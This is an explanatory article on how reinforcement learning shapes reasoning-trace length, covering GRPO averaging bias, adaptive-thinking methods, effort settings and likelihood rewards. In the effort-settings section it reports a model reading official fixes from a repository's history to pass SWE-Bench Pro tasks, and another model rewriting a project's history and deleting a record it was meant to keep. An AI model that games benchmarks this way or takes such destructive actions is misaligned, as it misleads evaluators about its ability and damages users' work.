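Most responses to easy problems are right, and the short ones get four times as much reinforcement per token as the long ones. Most responses to hard problems are wrong, and the long ones get a quarter as much discouragement per token as the short ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the extreme cases, in which GRPO favors shorter responses if it trains only on right answers and longer ones if it trains only on wrong answers.

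This effect has limits. Averaging changes nothing in groups where every response is right. Long wrong responses still become less probable, though more slowly than short wrong ones. If short and long responses to a problem are right equally often, the extra increase in probability for short right responses cancels the extra decrease for short wrong ones on average. So averaging should mainly lengthen the responses that turn out wrong.

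Liu and colleagues' experiment supports this prediction. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, their corrected version of it. Responses got longer under both methods as the reward rose, but only under GRPO did they keep getting longer after progress had slowed. Wrong responses on the tests were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO. However, Dr. GRPO removes both the averaging and the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the averaging.

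Liu and colleagues found the same averaging in all five open-source implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization they checked, although the method's formula does not include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every sequence has the same length. Dividing by a constant instead of the sequence length removes the bias.

### Training a model to choose

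Zhang and colleagues' AdaptThink instead trains a model to choose at the first token whether to write a trace. To skip the trace, the model starts its response with the tag that closes the thinking section. It then writes a short worked solution rather than a direct answer. For a 7-billion-parameter version of R1, these solutions averaged 697 tokens on MATH-500.

The aim is to skip as often as possible without becoming less accurate than the original model. Training has four steps:

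1. The original model answers each training problem 16 times. Its average reward, R̄, is the baseline for that problem.
2. The model in training also responds 16 times. The program forces half of the responses to start with the closing tag and the other half with a common opening word such as "Alright". The model writes the rest.
3. Each response gets the advantage A = R − R̄, where R is its outcome reward, plus a bonus δ if it skipped the trace.
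4. The update uses these advantages in the usual way, but corrects for the forced first token.

After training, the model chooses the first token itself. As in the toy model, skipping is better when the gain from reasoning is less than the length cost, δ. Zhang and colleagues set δ to 0.05 and trained on 40,000 math problems. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy, with average tokens in brackets.

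| Test set | Original, with traces | Original, without traces | AdaptThink | Traces skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.9% (682) | 85.1% (283) | 91.0% (309) | 99.6% |
| MATH-500 | 90.2% (3,674) | 80.6% (697) | 92.0% (1,875) | 76.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 53.5% (10,306) | 24.2% (1,929) | 55.6% (8,599) | 6.3% |

With AdaptThink, the model learned to skip the reasoning trace on most easy problems but few hard ones. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, AdaptThink raised average accuracy by 2.4 points and shortened responses by 53%, while ordinary reinforcement learning with a length penalty raised accuracy by 2.0 points and shortened responses by 25%. The accuracy gain therefore probably comes mostly from the reinforcement learning, and the main benefit of the switch is the extra saving in tokens.

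The size of δ matters a great deal on hard problems, as these results for the smaller model show.

| δ | Skipped, GSM8K | Skipped, AIME 2024 | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | Average change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.4% | 0.2% | 34.8% | −33% |
| 0.02 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 31.3% | −39% |
| 0.05 | 86.9% | 40.4% | 31.0% | −53% |
| 0.1 | 91.7% | 83.5% | 26.7% | −65% |

Even with no bonus, the model skipped 70% of its traces on GSM8K. Before this training, the model was 9 points less accurate on the same benchmark without traces, so training must have improved its short solutions enough to make the traces unnecessary.

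At δ = 0.1, the model skipped most of its traces on the AIME, although traces had originally raised its score there by 15 points. One likely reason is that AdaptThink gives the bonus for skipping a trace even when the answer is wrong. If the model never solves a problem, a wrong answer without a trace gets an advantage of +0.1 and a wrong answer with one gets 0. The model therefore learns to skip the trace on problems it can't solve, and this habit could spread to hard problems that it could solve with a trace.

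### How the switch gets stuck

Without the forced first tokens, training can produce a model that always reasons or never does. Zhang and colleagues started from a model that almost never skipped its reasoning trace. Plain GRPO therefore had no responses without a trace to reinforce, and the model kept reasoning about every problem.

Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) saw the opposite in *AdaThinking-E*, where they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images of documents. They fine-tuned it on two versions of every example, one with a reasoning trace and one without, then applied plain GRPO. The model soon stopped reasoning altogether, even on hard questions.

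Wang and colleagues blame the averaging over tokens, which makes updates larger for short responses. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because its effect cancels out on average when both options are equally accurate. But larger updates also magnify chance differences between samples, and an option that becomes rare has few opportunities to recover. The model was also already close to one extreme after fine-tuning, when it reasoned on only about 10% of the questions in two of the tests.

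*Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a second cause, which applies when short responses earn extra reward. A right answer with a long trace can then earn less than the group average, so GRPO discourages it. In the easy-problem example, every long response was right and still got an advantage of −1. With a small length penalty, this happens only when the whole group is right. With a larger penalty, it can also happen in groups that include wrong answers. For example, a right answer might earn 1 without a trace and 0.5 with a trace. If four responses are right without a trace, three are right with a trace and one is wrong, the average reward is 0.69, so training discourages the three right responses with traces.

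### Methods that keep both options

Xu and colleagues prevent this by keeping length out of the reward. They compute the GRPO advantage from correctness alone, then add a small bonus, δ, for correct answers that have no reasoning trace. In a group where every answer is correct, the long responses get 0 instead of −1 and the short ones get δ instead of +1. Some pressure against reasoning remains, because raising the probability of one option lowers the probability of the other. But the strength of that pressure now depends on δ, which developers can set.

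They also adjust the averaging over tokens. Under GRPO, a token in a 200-token response counts four times as much as one in an 800-token response. Their method lets developers set this ratio anywhere between four and one. It also gives extra weight to the token that decides whether to reason, because the other tokens in a long trace would otherwise outweigh it.

After fine-tuning on responses with and without reasoning traces, a 7-billion-parameter model skipped the trace more or less at random, on 45% of MATH-500 problems and 42% of 2024 AIME problems. After reinforcement learning, it skipped the trace on 78% of MATH-500 problems and 12.5% of AIME problems. Compared with a version that always reasoned, it used 44% fewer tokens and scored 3.6 points higher on average across three math tests. AdaptThink, starting from the same fine-tuned model, used 40% fewer tokens and left average accuracy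 unchanged.

Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, pay a bonus only for right answers and make it depend on the difficulty of the problem. They first measure how often the original model solves the problem and how many tokens it uses. A right answer without a trace gets the full bonus, and one with a trace gets this share of it:

exp(−0.9 × original pass rate × length / original average length)

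If the original model always solves the problem, a trace of average length gets 41% of the bonus and one twice as long gets 17%. Length matters much less if the model solves the problem only one time in ten, when the same traces get 91% and 84%. When2Think also compares rewards across problems instead of within a group, which keeps small differences in length from turning into large advantages on easy problems.

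Shim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 and measured the share of problems it solved at least once in three attempts. On the 2024 AIME, that share rose from 46% to 56% while the model used 27.9% fewer tokens. On MATH-500, the model reasoned on about 20% of the easiest problems and more than 70% of the hardest.

The model wrote a trace for every AIME problem, so the switch did not produce the AIME result. A version that could not skip its traces scored 57%. DeepScaleR-Preview, a standard reasoning model trained on the same set of problems, scored 58% with fewer tokens than When2Think. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems, When2Think matched DeepScaleR-Preview with 23% fewer tokens, but used 78% more tokens than the model it started from. The method therefore seems to save computation mainly on easier problems, and only compared with models that already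 reason at length.

AdaThinking-E trains the deciding token separately from the rest of the response. The token's reward depends on H, the uncertainty of the choice, which is 1 when both options are equally likely and 0 when one is certain:

reward ≈ w · [(1 − s) · H + s · (1 − H)]

The weight w is higher for the option that gets more answers right. The schedule s starts at 0.02, reaches 0.5 after 40% of training, and ends at almost 1. The reward favors an even split early on, so that the model samples both options, and a definite choice later. Wang and colleagues compared this schedule with rewarding only uncertainty or only certainty throughout training. ChartQA is a set of mostly easy questions about charts, and OCR-Reasoning is harder.

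| Training | ChartQA accuracy | Reasoned on ChartQA | OCR-Reasoning accuracy | Reasoned on OCR-Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 87.6% | 9.2% | 21.6% | 10.4% |
| Certainty throughout | 87.8% | 0% | 18.7% | 0% |
| Uncertainty throughout | 88.1% | 75.6% | 23.7% | 48.4% |
| Uncertainty first, then certainty | 89.1% | 24.3% | 26.5% | 61.9% |

The schedule prevented collapse and led the model to reason more on the harder test. Wang and colleagues say that the model discovers when to think without human preferences, but the weight w encodes human preferences for skipping the trace when both options do equally well and for reasoning when both do equally badly. On problems that neither option solves, AdaptThink instead favors skipping the trace. The better policy depends on whether more training would make those problems solvable.

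### Traces that are too short and too long

All these methods require someone to choose how strongly to push for short responses. Nohara and colleagues looked for the best length by training three models of up to 4 billion parameters with length penalties of different strengths. Accuracy usually rose with average response length up to a point, then leveled off or fell. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on the 2024 AIME when a penalty kept its responses to about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% without a penalty, when its responses ran to more than 12,000. The pattern was weaker in Qwen3-1.7B, which did about as well or slightly better without a penalty.

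To find out why, they sampled many answers per problem and measured how often the most common answer was right and what share of the samples disagreed with it. In models that wrote too little, the answers were scattered, and the most common one was often wrong. As responses got longer, the most common answer was right more often, even after average accuracy stopped rising. But in the models with the longest responses, more of the samples disagreed with it.

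The best length therefore depends on how people use the model. If 40% of the samples give the right answer and the rest are spread over many wrong ones, a majority vote picks the right answer, but a user who asks once gets a wrong answer 60% of the time. Longer traces are more useful for voting, while medium-length traces are more useful for a single answer.

The peak may also move with more training. Nohara and colleagues trained all the versions of a model for the same number of updates, but Yeo and colleagues' comparison of length limits suggests that models need more training to use longer traces well. The models with the longest responses may therefore have been undertrained.

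### Effort settings in commercial models

Commercial models usually have an effort setting, which lets users partly decide how much the model reasons. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists the options for several models from mid-2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models have the settings "none", "low", "medium", "high" and "xhigh", plus an even more expensive "max". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 has the same levels. "None" turns extended thinking off, and at the other levels the model decides how much to think, using the setting as a guide. Google's Gemini models also have low and high settings.

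Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic introduced this kind of automatic choice, which it calls adaptive thinking, with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Earlier models used a fixed thinking budget.

Developers train these effort settings in different ways. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss learned to follow effort keywords in its instructions. DeepSeek trained specialist versions of V4 with different length penalties and length limits, then combined them into one model. Moonshot penalized Kimi K3 when it exceeded a token budget for the problem. Thinking Machines Lab gave its model Inkling an effort value and a penalty for each token during reinforcement learning. Most of these methods use length-dependent rewards, which teach a model to write more at higher settings but do not guarantee that it will solve every problem it solves at lower ones.

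Users can notice when a company lowers a model's default reasoning effort. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable. But users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, yet most people kept the default. The company called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it on April 7.

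Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that some users suspected Anthropic of saving computing power for other models, which the company denied. Two other changes made Claude Code worse that spring. A bug introduced on March 26 deleted earlier reasoning from some sessions, and an instruction added on April 16 limited the length of responses. The effort setting therefore can't account for all the complaints, but the first ones came in early March, before either of these other changes.

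### What higher effort buys

Sun and colleagues tested eight models on competition math, graduate-level science questions and two sets of programming and computer tasks. Higher effort usually improved the total score. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, got 76% on the 2026 AIME at low effort and 97% at xhigh.

However, models sometimes failed tasks they had solved at a lower setting. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to xhigh effort on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before. GLM-5.2 passed one task at lower effort but failed it at maximum effort because it rewrote a project's history and removed a record it was supposed to keep.

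Chance makes some losses inevitable, because each model tried each of these tasks only once per setting. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task at both settings, a quarter of the time it will succeed at the lower one and fail at the higher one. Sun and colleagues also analyzed another set of programming tasks with four attempts per setting, and counted a task as lost only if all four attempts at the higher setting failed. Claude Sonnet 5 still lost 12 tasks and gained seven going from high to xhigh effort. But Sun and colleagues conclude that losses occur about as often as expected by chance. Their results show that a user can't count on higher effort to preserve earlier successes, but they don't show that extra reasoning makes particular tasks harder.

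The evidence of wasted effort is stronger. On tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. GPT-5.6-sol's average cost on such programming tasks rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh, partly because it took 28 steps instead of 15. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 got full marks on two tasks at all five effort levels, though the cost of one of them rose with each level.

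Turning reasoning off can also cost more than keeping it at low effort. On one set of tasks that GPT-5.6-luna always solved, it averaged 21.5 steps without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. Running without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much because the model had to reread a longer history at each step.

Some of the apparent benefit of high effort came from finding the answer instead of working it out. In SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repairs, the project's history sometimes contained the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol looked at that fix in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at xhigh effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at xhigh fell from 77% to 59%, the same as its score at low effort. The sample had only 44 tasks, and some other models still did better at their highest effort setting.

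The effect of reasoning effort also differs between models. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, OpenAI's Sol improved from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high effort, while Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. Sol still did worse at high effort on some types of question. The researchers suggest that models may use more details of an image when they reason more, without interpreting those details correctly.

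Sun and colleagues asked models to choose an effort level for each task after reading its description, but the models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. A simpler method was to start at the lowest level and retry at the highest if a check showed that the first attempt failed. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol scored 88.6% with this method, compared with 83.0% when it always used xhigh, and the method cost 17% less.

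Part of that improvement comes from having a second attempt. On the programming tasks with four attempts per setting, GPT-5.6-sol solved 77% when it tried low effort first and then xhigh, at $3.80 per task. Two attempts at xhigh solved 80% but cost $6.04, and two at low effort solved 60% for $1.69. The method also needs a reliable way to check the answer, which many users don't have.

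## How the training objective treats a bad reasoning sample

Even without a length penalty, training can discourage reasoning if occasional bad reasoning traces lower the reward enough. How much they lower it depends on how the reward combines good and bad traces. The method of combining them matters most when developers know the right answer and reward a trace for making that answer more probable, instead of sampling an answer and checking it.

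### Three ways to score the same traces

Call the known right answer a*. After the model writes a trace z for question x, the training program can append a* and compute its probability, π(a*|x, z), in one pass. It needs no checker, so this also works for questions whose answers software can't verify, such as proofs. There are three common ways to combine the results over many traces:

- expected probability: E[π(a*|x, z)]
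- expected log-probability: E[log π(a*|x, z)]
- log of the expected probability: log E[π(a*|x, z)]

E is the average over traces sampled from π(z|x), and log is the natural logarithm.

If only one string counts as right, the expected probability equals the pass rate. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use this expected probability in their method, VeriFree. They prove that its updates are less noisy than those from a reward of 0 or 1, because they don't depend on which answer the model samples.

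The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so the average of several logs is never greater than the log of their average. This is Jensen's inequality:

E[log π(a*|x, z)] ≤ log E[π(a*|x, z)]

The two sides are equal only if every trace the model might write gives a* the same probability. According to the proof in *RLP*, this happens when the model ignores its trace or always writes the same one.

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang et al., 2025) shows exactly how far the expected log-probability of the right answer falls below the log of the pass rate. This gap equals the KL divergence between the model's distribution over traces and the same distribution reweighted by how probable each trace makes the right answer. Maximizing the expected log-probability therefore means maximizing the log of the pass rate while keeping the gap small. A model can shrink the gap by writing fewer bad traces,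 by relying less on its trace, or by writing no trace at all.

### A worked example

In a made-up example, a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.6 if it skips reasoning. If it reasons, nine traces in ten give the right answer a probability of 0.95, and one in ten gives it 0.001.

| Behavior | Expected probability | Expected log-probability | Log of expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
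| Direct answer | 0.600 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Reasoning, 0.001 after a bad trace | 0.855 | −0.74 | −0.16 |
| Reasoning, 0.2 after a bad trace | 0.875 | −0.21 | −0.13 |

In the toy model, reasoning raises the pass rate, which is the expected probability of a correct answer, by 25.5 points, but it lowers the expected log-probability by 0.23. With reasoning, the expected log-probability is 0.9 × log 0.95 + 0.1 × log 0.001 = −0.05 − 0.69, so the one bad trace in ten accounts for 94% of the loss. Training on the expected log-probability would therefore push the model to stop reasoning, even without a length penalty, while training on the expected probability would favor reasoning.

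In the last row, the model learns to give the right answer a probability of 20% even after a bad trace, and reasoning again scores higher than skipping it. Raising that probability from 0.1% to 1% is enough, and so is reducing the share of bad traces from 10% to below 6.7%. A bad sample can therefore teach a model to stop reasoning, to answer correctly despite bad reasoning, or to reason better. Stopping may be the easiest to learn, since it can require changing only one choice at the start of the response.

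A model often can't tell that its trace is bad, so it can learn to tolerate bad traces by hedging after good ones too. Suppose that raising the right answer's probability to 0.2 after bad traces means lowering it from 0.95 to 0.85 after good ones. The expected log-probability still improves, from −0.74 to −0.31, but the expected probability falls from 0.855 to 0.785. A model trained on the expected log-probability may therefore hedge more than is best for its pass rate.

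### Averaging before taking the log

For a single question, the log of the expected probability always ranks behaviors in the same order as the expected probability. The two differ in how much weight they give to each question. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expands the log as a series in the failure rate, where p is the pass rate:

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

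Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes only the first term. The later terms matter little when the pass rate p is close to 1 and a great deal when it is close to 0. The gradient of the full objective is the ordinary gradient divided by p, so a question with a 10% pass rate gets nine times the weight of one with a 90% pass rate.

The paper's method, MaxRL, is a small change to the usual training code. It divides each advantage by the group's mean reward, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If seven of eight responses are right, the wrong one gets an advantage of −1, compared with −2.65 under GRPO. If only one is right, it gets +7 instead of +2.65. MaxRL therefore penalizes rare failures less than GRPO does and reinforces rare successes more.

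This weighting could also preserve reasoning when most problems are easy. In the toy model with a length penalty, reasoning dies out under GRPO once about 69% of problems are easy. Dividing by the mean reward raises that threshold to about 95%.

The idea is older than reasoning models. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, treated the trace as a latent variable, something that affects the answer but is missing from the data. Their training sets contained questions and answers without worked solutions, and they maximized the log of the probability of the right answer, averaged over all possible traces. The gradient of this objective is an average over the traces that lead to the right answer, but a model can't sample only those directly. Their method, TRICE, approximates it as follows:

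1. For each question, store one trace, which the model may write with the right answer as a hint.
2. During training, sample a new trace without the hint.
3. If the new trace leads to the right answer, store it in place of the old one. Otherwise keep the old one.
4. Train the model to make the stored trace more probable, provided it is correct.

When a new trace is wrong, TRICE keeps the correct one it has stored. It also learns from the wrong trace by making it less probable, with a weight roughly equal to the model's current accuracy. If the model is right 90% of the time, a new correct trace gets a weight of about 0.1. If the new trace is wrong, it gets −0.9 and the stored correct trace gets 1. On grade-school math and a set of hard language tasks, TRICE generally did better than STaR, an earlier method that fine-tunes a model on its own successful traces. Phan and colleagues argue that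 STaR gives too little weight to difficult questions, for which it often has no successful trace.

In TRICE, the answer is whatever the trace ends with, so training can only improve the traces and can't teach the model to give a right answer after a bad trace. Training on the expected log-probability can do both.

### The two parts of the gradient

Written as a sum over traces, the expected log-probability is

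J = Σ π(z|x) · log π(a*|x, z)

A change in the model's weights affects both factors, so the product rule gives

∇J = Σ ∇π(z|x) · log π(a*|x, z) + Σ π(z|x) · ∇log π(a*|x, z)

Since ∇π = π · ∇log π, both sums are averages over sampled traces:

∇J = E[log π(a*|x, z) · ∇log π(z|x) + ∇log π(a*|x, z)]

The trace term, the part with ∇log π(z|x), makes useful traces more common. It is reinforcement learning on the trace, with the log-probability of the right answer as the reward. That reward is never positive, so developers subtract the average reward for other traces on the same question. In the example, a good trace then gets an advantage of about +0.69 and a bad one about −6.2.

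The remaining part, the answer term, is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a*, given the question and whatever trace the model wrote. It isn't multiplied by the reward, so it applies in full after bad traces. Bad traces also produce the largest updates, because the right answer is improbable after them. If a* is a single token, the push on its raw score is 1 minus its current probability, which is 0.999 after a bad trace and 0.05 after a good one. In the example, bad traces are 10% of the samples but account for 69% of the total push on the answer.

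The expected probability has the same two parts, but multiplies both by π(a*|x, z):

E[π(a*|x, z) · (∇log π(z|x) + ∇log π(a*|x, z))]

In the example, the answer term after a bad trace now has a weight of 0.001, and bad traces supply only 0.2% of the push. Zhou and colleagues consider this an advantage. They describe a trace that concludes there are 7 apples when the right answer is 6, and argue that training the model to answer 6 after that trace teaches it to give answers that don't match its reasoning.

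But the same update could make the model more robust. The traces are the model's own, so the answer term gives it practice at answering correctly after its own mistakes, which it can't get from fine-tuning on other people's correct solutions. It might learn to check the trace against the question, to ignore the trace and answer from the question, or to memorize the answer. All of these raise the probability of 6 after "7 apples", but if the model ignores the trace, its reasoning no longer affects its answer. The length of the answer probably matters too, because the model can correct a mistake partway through writing a proof but not in a one-number answer.

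Tang and colleagues' experiments show that the answer term can help or hurt. Their method, JEPO, gives it an adjustable weight. On MATH, where answers are short, weights between 0 and 0.01 worked best. They suspect that larger weights made the model memorize answers regardless of the quality of the trace. On proofs, a weight of about 1 worked best, and without the answer term the model learned more slowly and leveled off at a worse score. They argue that the best weights differ because a trace for a short math problem contains the whole solution, so the answer follows easily, whereas a trace for a proof is usually an outline, and the model still has to learn to write the proof.

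### Log-probability rewards on short answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of these rewards. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on four datasets. MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000) contain math problems with short answers. Alpaca, which contains general instructions and responses, and NuminaProof, which contains mathematical proofs, have about 50,000 examples each, mostly with long answers that software can't check.

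They compared an ordinary reward for right answers with two alternatives, the probability of the reference answer, as in VeriFree, and its log-probability. They also tested JEPO and versions of the two alternatives that average over the answer's tokens. As a baseline, they fine-tuned the models to give the answer without a reasoning trace. The table shows some of the results for Llama on MATH. "Greedy" accuracy uses the most probable token at every step, and "sampled" accuracy uses temperature 1. Perplexity measures how improbable the reference answer is per token, and a perfect score is 1.

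| Training | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity | Trace length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 | 327 |
| Reward for right answers | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 | 321 |
| Probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 | 314 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 | 299 |
| Fine-tuning without a trace | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 | 5 |

The three rewards gave similar accuracy under greedy decoding. But sampling lowered the log-probability model's accuracy by 8.6 points, and the probability model's by only 2.8. Hedging would produce this larger drop, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues say that the log-probability model keeps some probability on every plausible answer, so it is rarely confident in a wrong one. They think sampling also explains why log-probability rewards looked weak on MATH in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

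The gap in Jensen's inequality shrank too. Kwiatkowski and colleagues estimated the log of the expected probability from 32 traces per question and compared it with the expected log-probability. The two differed by 0.65 per answer token for the probability model (−1.32 and −1.97) and by 0.11 for the log-probability model (−0.68 and −0.79), so the right answer's probability varied less from one trace to another after log-probability training. The log-probability model tolerated bad traces better but still used its reasoning on these problems, since the model that answered without a trace was right only 14.4% of the time.

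With log-probability rewards, traces on both math datasets got shorter early in training and then grew longer again. By the end, they were longer than at the start in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. Qwen's traces on DeepScaleR, for example, grew from 218 to 533 tokens. Rewards based on correct answers or on probability did not cause this early dip.

### The collapse on long answers

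On long answers, the traces became shorter and never returned to their earlier length. The table gives the average trace length in tokens before training and after training with each reward. A response with no reasoning counts as about 5 tokens because of the formatting.

| Model and data | Before | Log-probability | Average probability per token | JEPO | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 474 | 9 | 9 | 34 | 470 |
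| Qwen, proofs | 226 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 225 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 134 | 14 | 9 | 15 | 59 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 84 | 17 | 15 | 17 | 17 |

The models still got better at predicting the reference answers. With the log-probability reward, Llama's perplexity on proofs fell from 3.62 to 3.04, the same score it reached when fine-tuned without a reasoning trace. Once the reasoning had gone, only the answer term of the objective still had much effect, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that the method was then in effect supervised fine-tuning.

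The probability reward preserved long traces on proofs only because the models learned almost nothing. At a perplexity of 3.62, a 200-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹², so the reward is practically zero for every trace. VeriFree's experiments used answers of fewer than seven tokens. With these short answers, training raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning from 59.8% to 67.2%, and its responses grew from 613 to 776 tokens.

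The log's heavy penalty for rare bad traces, shown in the worked example, doesn't seem to fully explain the collapse. Using the average probability per token, which involves no logarithm, led to the same collapse. JEPO also failed to prevent it, even though it averages the probabilities of a group of traces before taking the log and so should penalize a rare bad trace far less. In the worked example, this averaging would raise the score for reasoning from −0.74 with one trace to −0.24 with two and −0.17 with four, while a direct answer scores −0.51.

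A simpler explanation is that typical traces, not just the rare bad ones, made the reference answers less probable. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, the reference answer had lower perplexity when it came directly after the question than when a trace came between them. If this explanation is right, the gain from reasoning was negative from the start.

### Proposed explanations and failed remedies

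Kwiatkowski and colleagues say they have "no complete explanation" for the changes in trace length. Their best evidence concerns the start of training. They sampled 1,000 traces for each of 100 problems from the Llama model before training and measured how trace length correlated with the log-probability of the right answer. Within a single question, longer traces tended to have lower log-probabilities, on both MATH and proofs. Training compares each trace with others for the same question, so this correlation favors shorter traces. When they used probability instead of log-probability on MATH, the average correlation within a question was slightly positive, which fits the absence of a dip in trace length in that setting.

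This explains why traces shrink but not why they recover only on short answers. One hypothesis is that long traces take longer to improve because it is harder to tell which of their many tokens helped. Short traces would then do better at first but worse later. But Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain why the probability reward causes no dip, and that if it were true, forcing traces to stay long should have helped, which it didn't.

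Another hypothesis is that a model can reason inside the network while it writes a long answer. A one-number answer has too few tokens for that, so the model needs a written trace. One suggested test is to use datasets that range gradually from short answers to long ones.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) describe another problem with long answers in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*. They estimate that only about 2–3% of the tokens in a typical long reference answer become noticeably more or less probable depending on the trace, so adding up the log-probabilities of all the tokens obscures the trace's effect. In one example, the model had to revise a paragraph in response to reviewers' comments, and the summed score ranked a trace that gave up above one that found the right change. Very improbable tokens, which often reflect only differences in style, add noise because small changes in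 their probability cause large changes in their log-probability. This noise could hide the benefit of a good trace, but it wouldn't by itself favor short traces over long ones. Xu and colleagues instead give more weight to the tokens whose probability varies most between traces, and report better results than other methods on four datasets.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **A stronger KL penalty.** Traces stayed longer, but the reference answers became less probable than without it.
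- **A penalty for short traces.** The model lost a fixed amount of reward for every token below a minimum, which they set at 100, 150, 300 or 500. They chose the amount to cancel out what the model had gained by shortening its traces in the first 40 updates. Traces stayed longer, but the reference answers again became less probable.
- **A warm start.** They had the original model write traces, then fine-tuned it on the reference answers that followed them, without training on the traces themselves. When they then applied the log-probability rewards, traces on proofs settled at around 100–200 tokens. Perplexity still only matched supervised fine-tuning.

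The warm start is the most informative of these because it amounts to training with the answer term alone. Once the model had learned to answer after its own traces, the objective pushed it less toward dropping them, much as in the last row of the worked example. The warm start removed a disadvantage of using the traces but didn't make them useful.

A penalty for short traces also doesn't distinguish useful reasoning from padding. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports a similar collapse under GRPO, after about 70 updates, on tasks that call for a judgment. Rewarding length prevented this, but the model filled its responses with repetitive nonsense up to the maximum length and its accuracy collapsed. The paper proposes rewarding length only when the final answer is correct. Doing this for proofs would require a way to check them, which likelihood rewards are meant to make unnecessary.

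### Longer training with JEPO

Tang and colleagues had better results on proofs. They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on a similar set drawn from about 58,000 proofs. After the same number of passes through the data, JEPO gave held-out proofs a higher likelihood than supervised fine-tuning did, and leveled off at a better score. They didn't measure trace length, so it is unclear how much reasoning the models kept. Comparing the methods by number of passes also favors JEPO, because it samples four traces for every question and so uses more computation per pass.

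Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute the difference to the training setup. By their account, Tang and colleagues trained about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. For their smaller model, Tang and colleagues used 128 questions per update, compared with Kwiatkowski and colleagues' 8, and a learning rate 25 times lower. Tang and colleagues also used larger models and a small KL penalty, which Kwiatkowski and colleagues left out of their main experiments on long answers. Nobody has varied these settings one at a time, so any of them could be responsible.

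Slower training could plausibly help if traces start out harmful and become useful only with practice, because a model that drops its traces within a few dozen updates has none left to improve. Traces did become useful with practice in Dong and colleagues' next-token experiment, where the model always had to write one. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also forced their models to keep writing traces on proofs, but this did not help within the computing power they had.

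## Why backtracking looks wasteful on easy problems and pays on hard ones

A model can also repair a bad reasoning trace before it answers by backtracking, which means abandoning or rechecking an earlier step. The model doesn't know in advance which steps are wrong, so it has to check many sound ones to find the few that need repair. This checking takes extra computation on every problem but helps only when the model has made a mistake.

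### What checking costs and gains

Suppose each step has a 2% chance of an error and one uncorrected error ruins the answer. The chance of a right answer is then 0.98ⁿ for a problem with n steps, which is 90% for five steps and 36% for 50. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) gives this rapid fall as the reason models need backtracking. If the model checks every step and fixes four out of five errors, the error rate per step drops to 0.4%, and the chance of a right answer rises to 98% for five steps and 82% for 50.

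| Errors per step | Steps | Right without checks | Right with checks | Gain (points) | Gain per check (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 | 90% | 98% | 7.6 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 50 | 36% | 82% | 45.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 95% | 99% | 3.9 | 0.08 |

At the same error rate, the long problem gains six times as much as the short one but needs ten times as many checks. Checking therefore becomes inefficient when the model rarely makes mistakes, not simply because a solution is short. Easy problems usually have both few steps and few mistakes.

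Checking can also do harm, because the model may change a correct step to a wrong one. If it does this to 0.5% of its correct steps, checking still raises accuracy on the 50-step problem from 36% to 64%, but it lowers accuracy on the five-step problem with a 0.1% error rate from 99.5% to 97.4%.

### How often backtracking fixes anything

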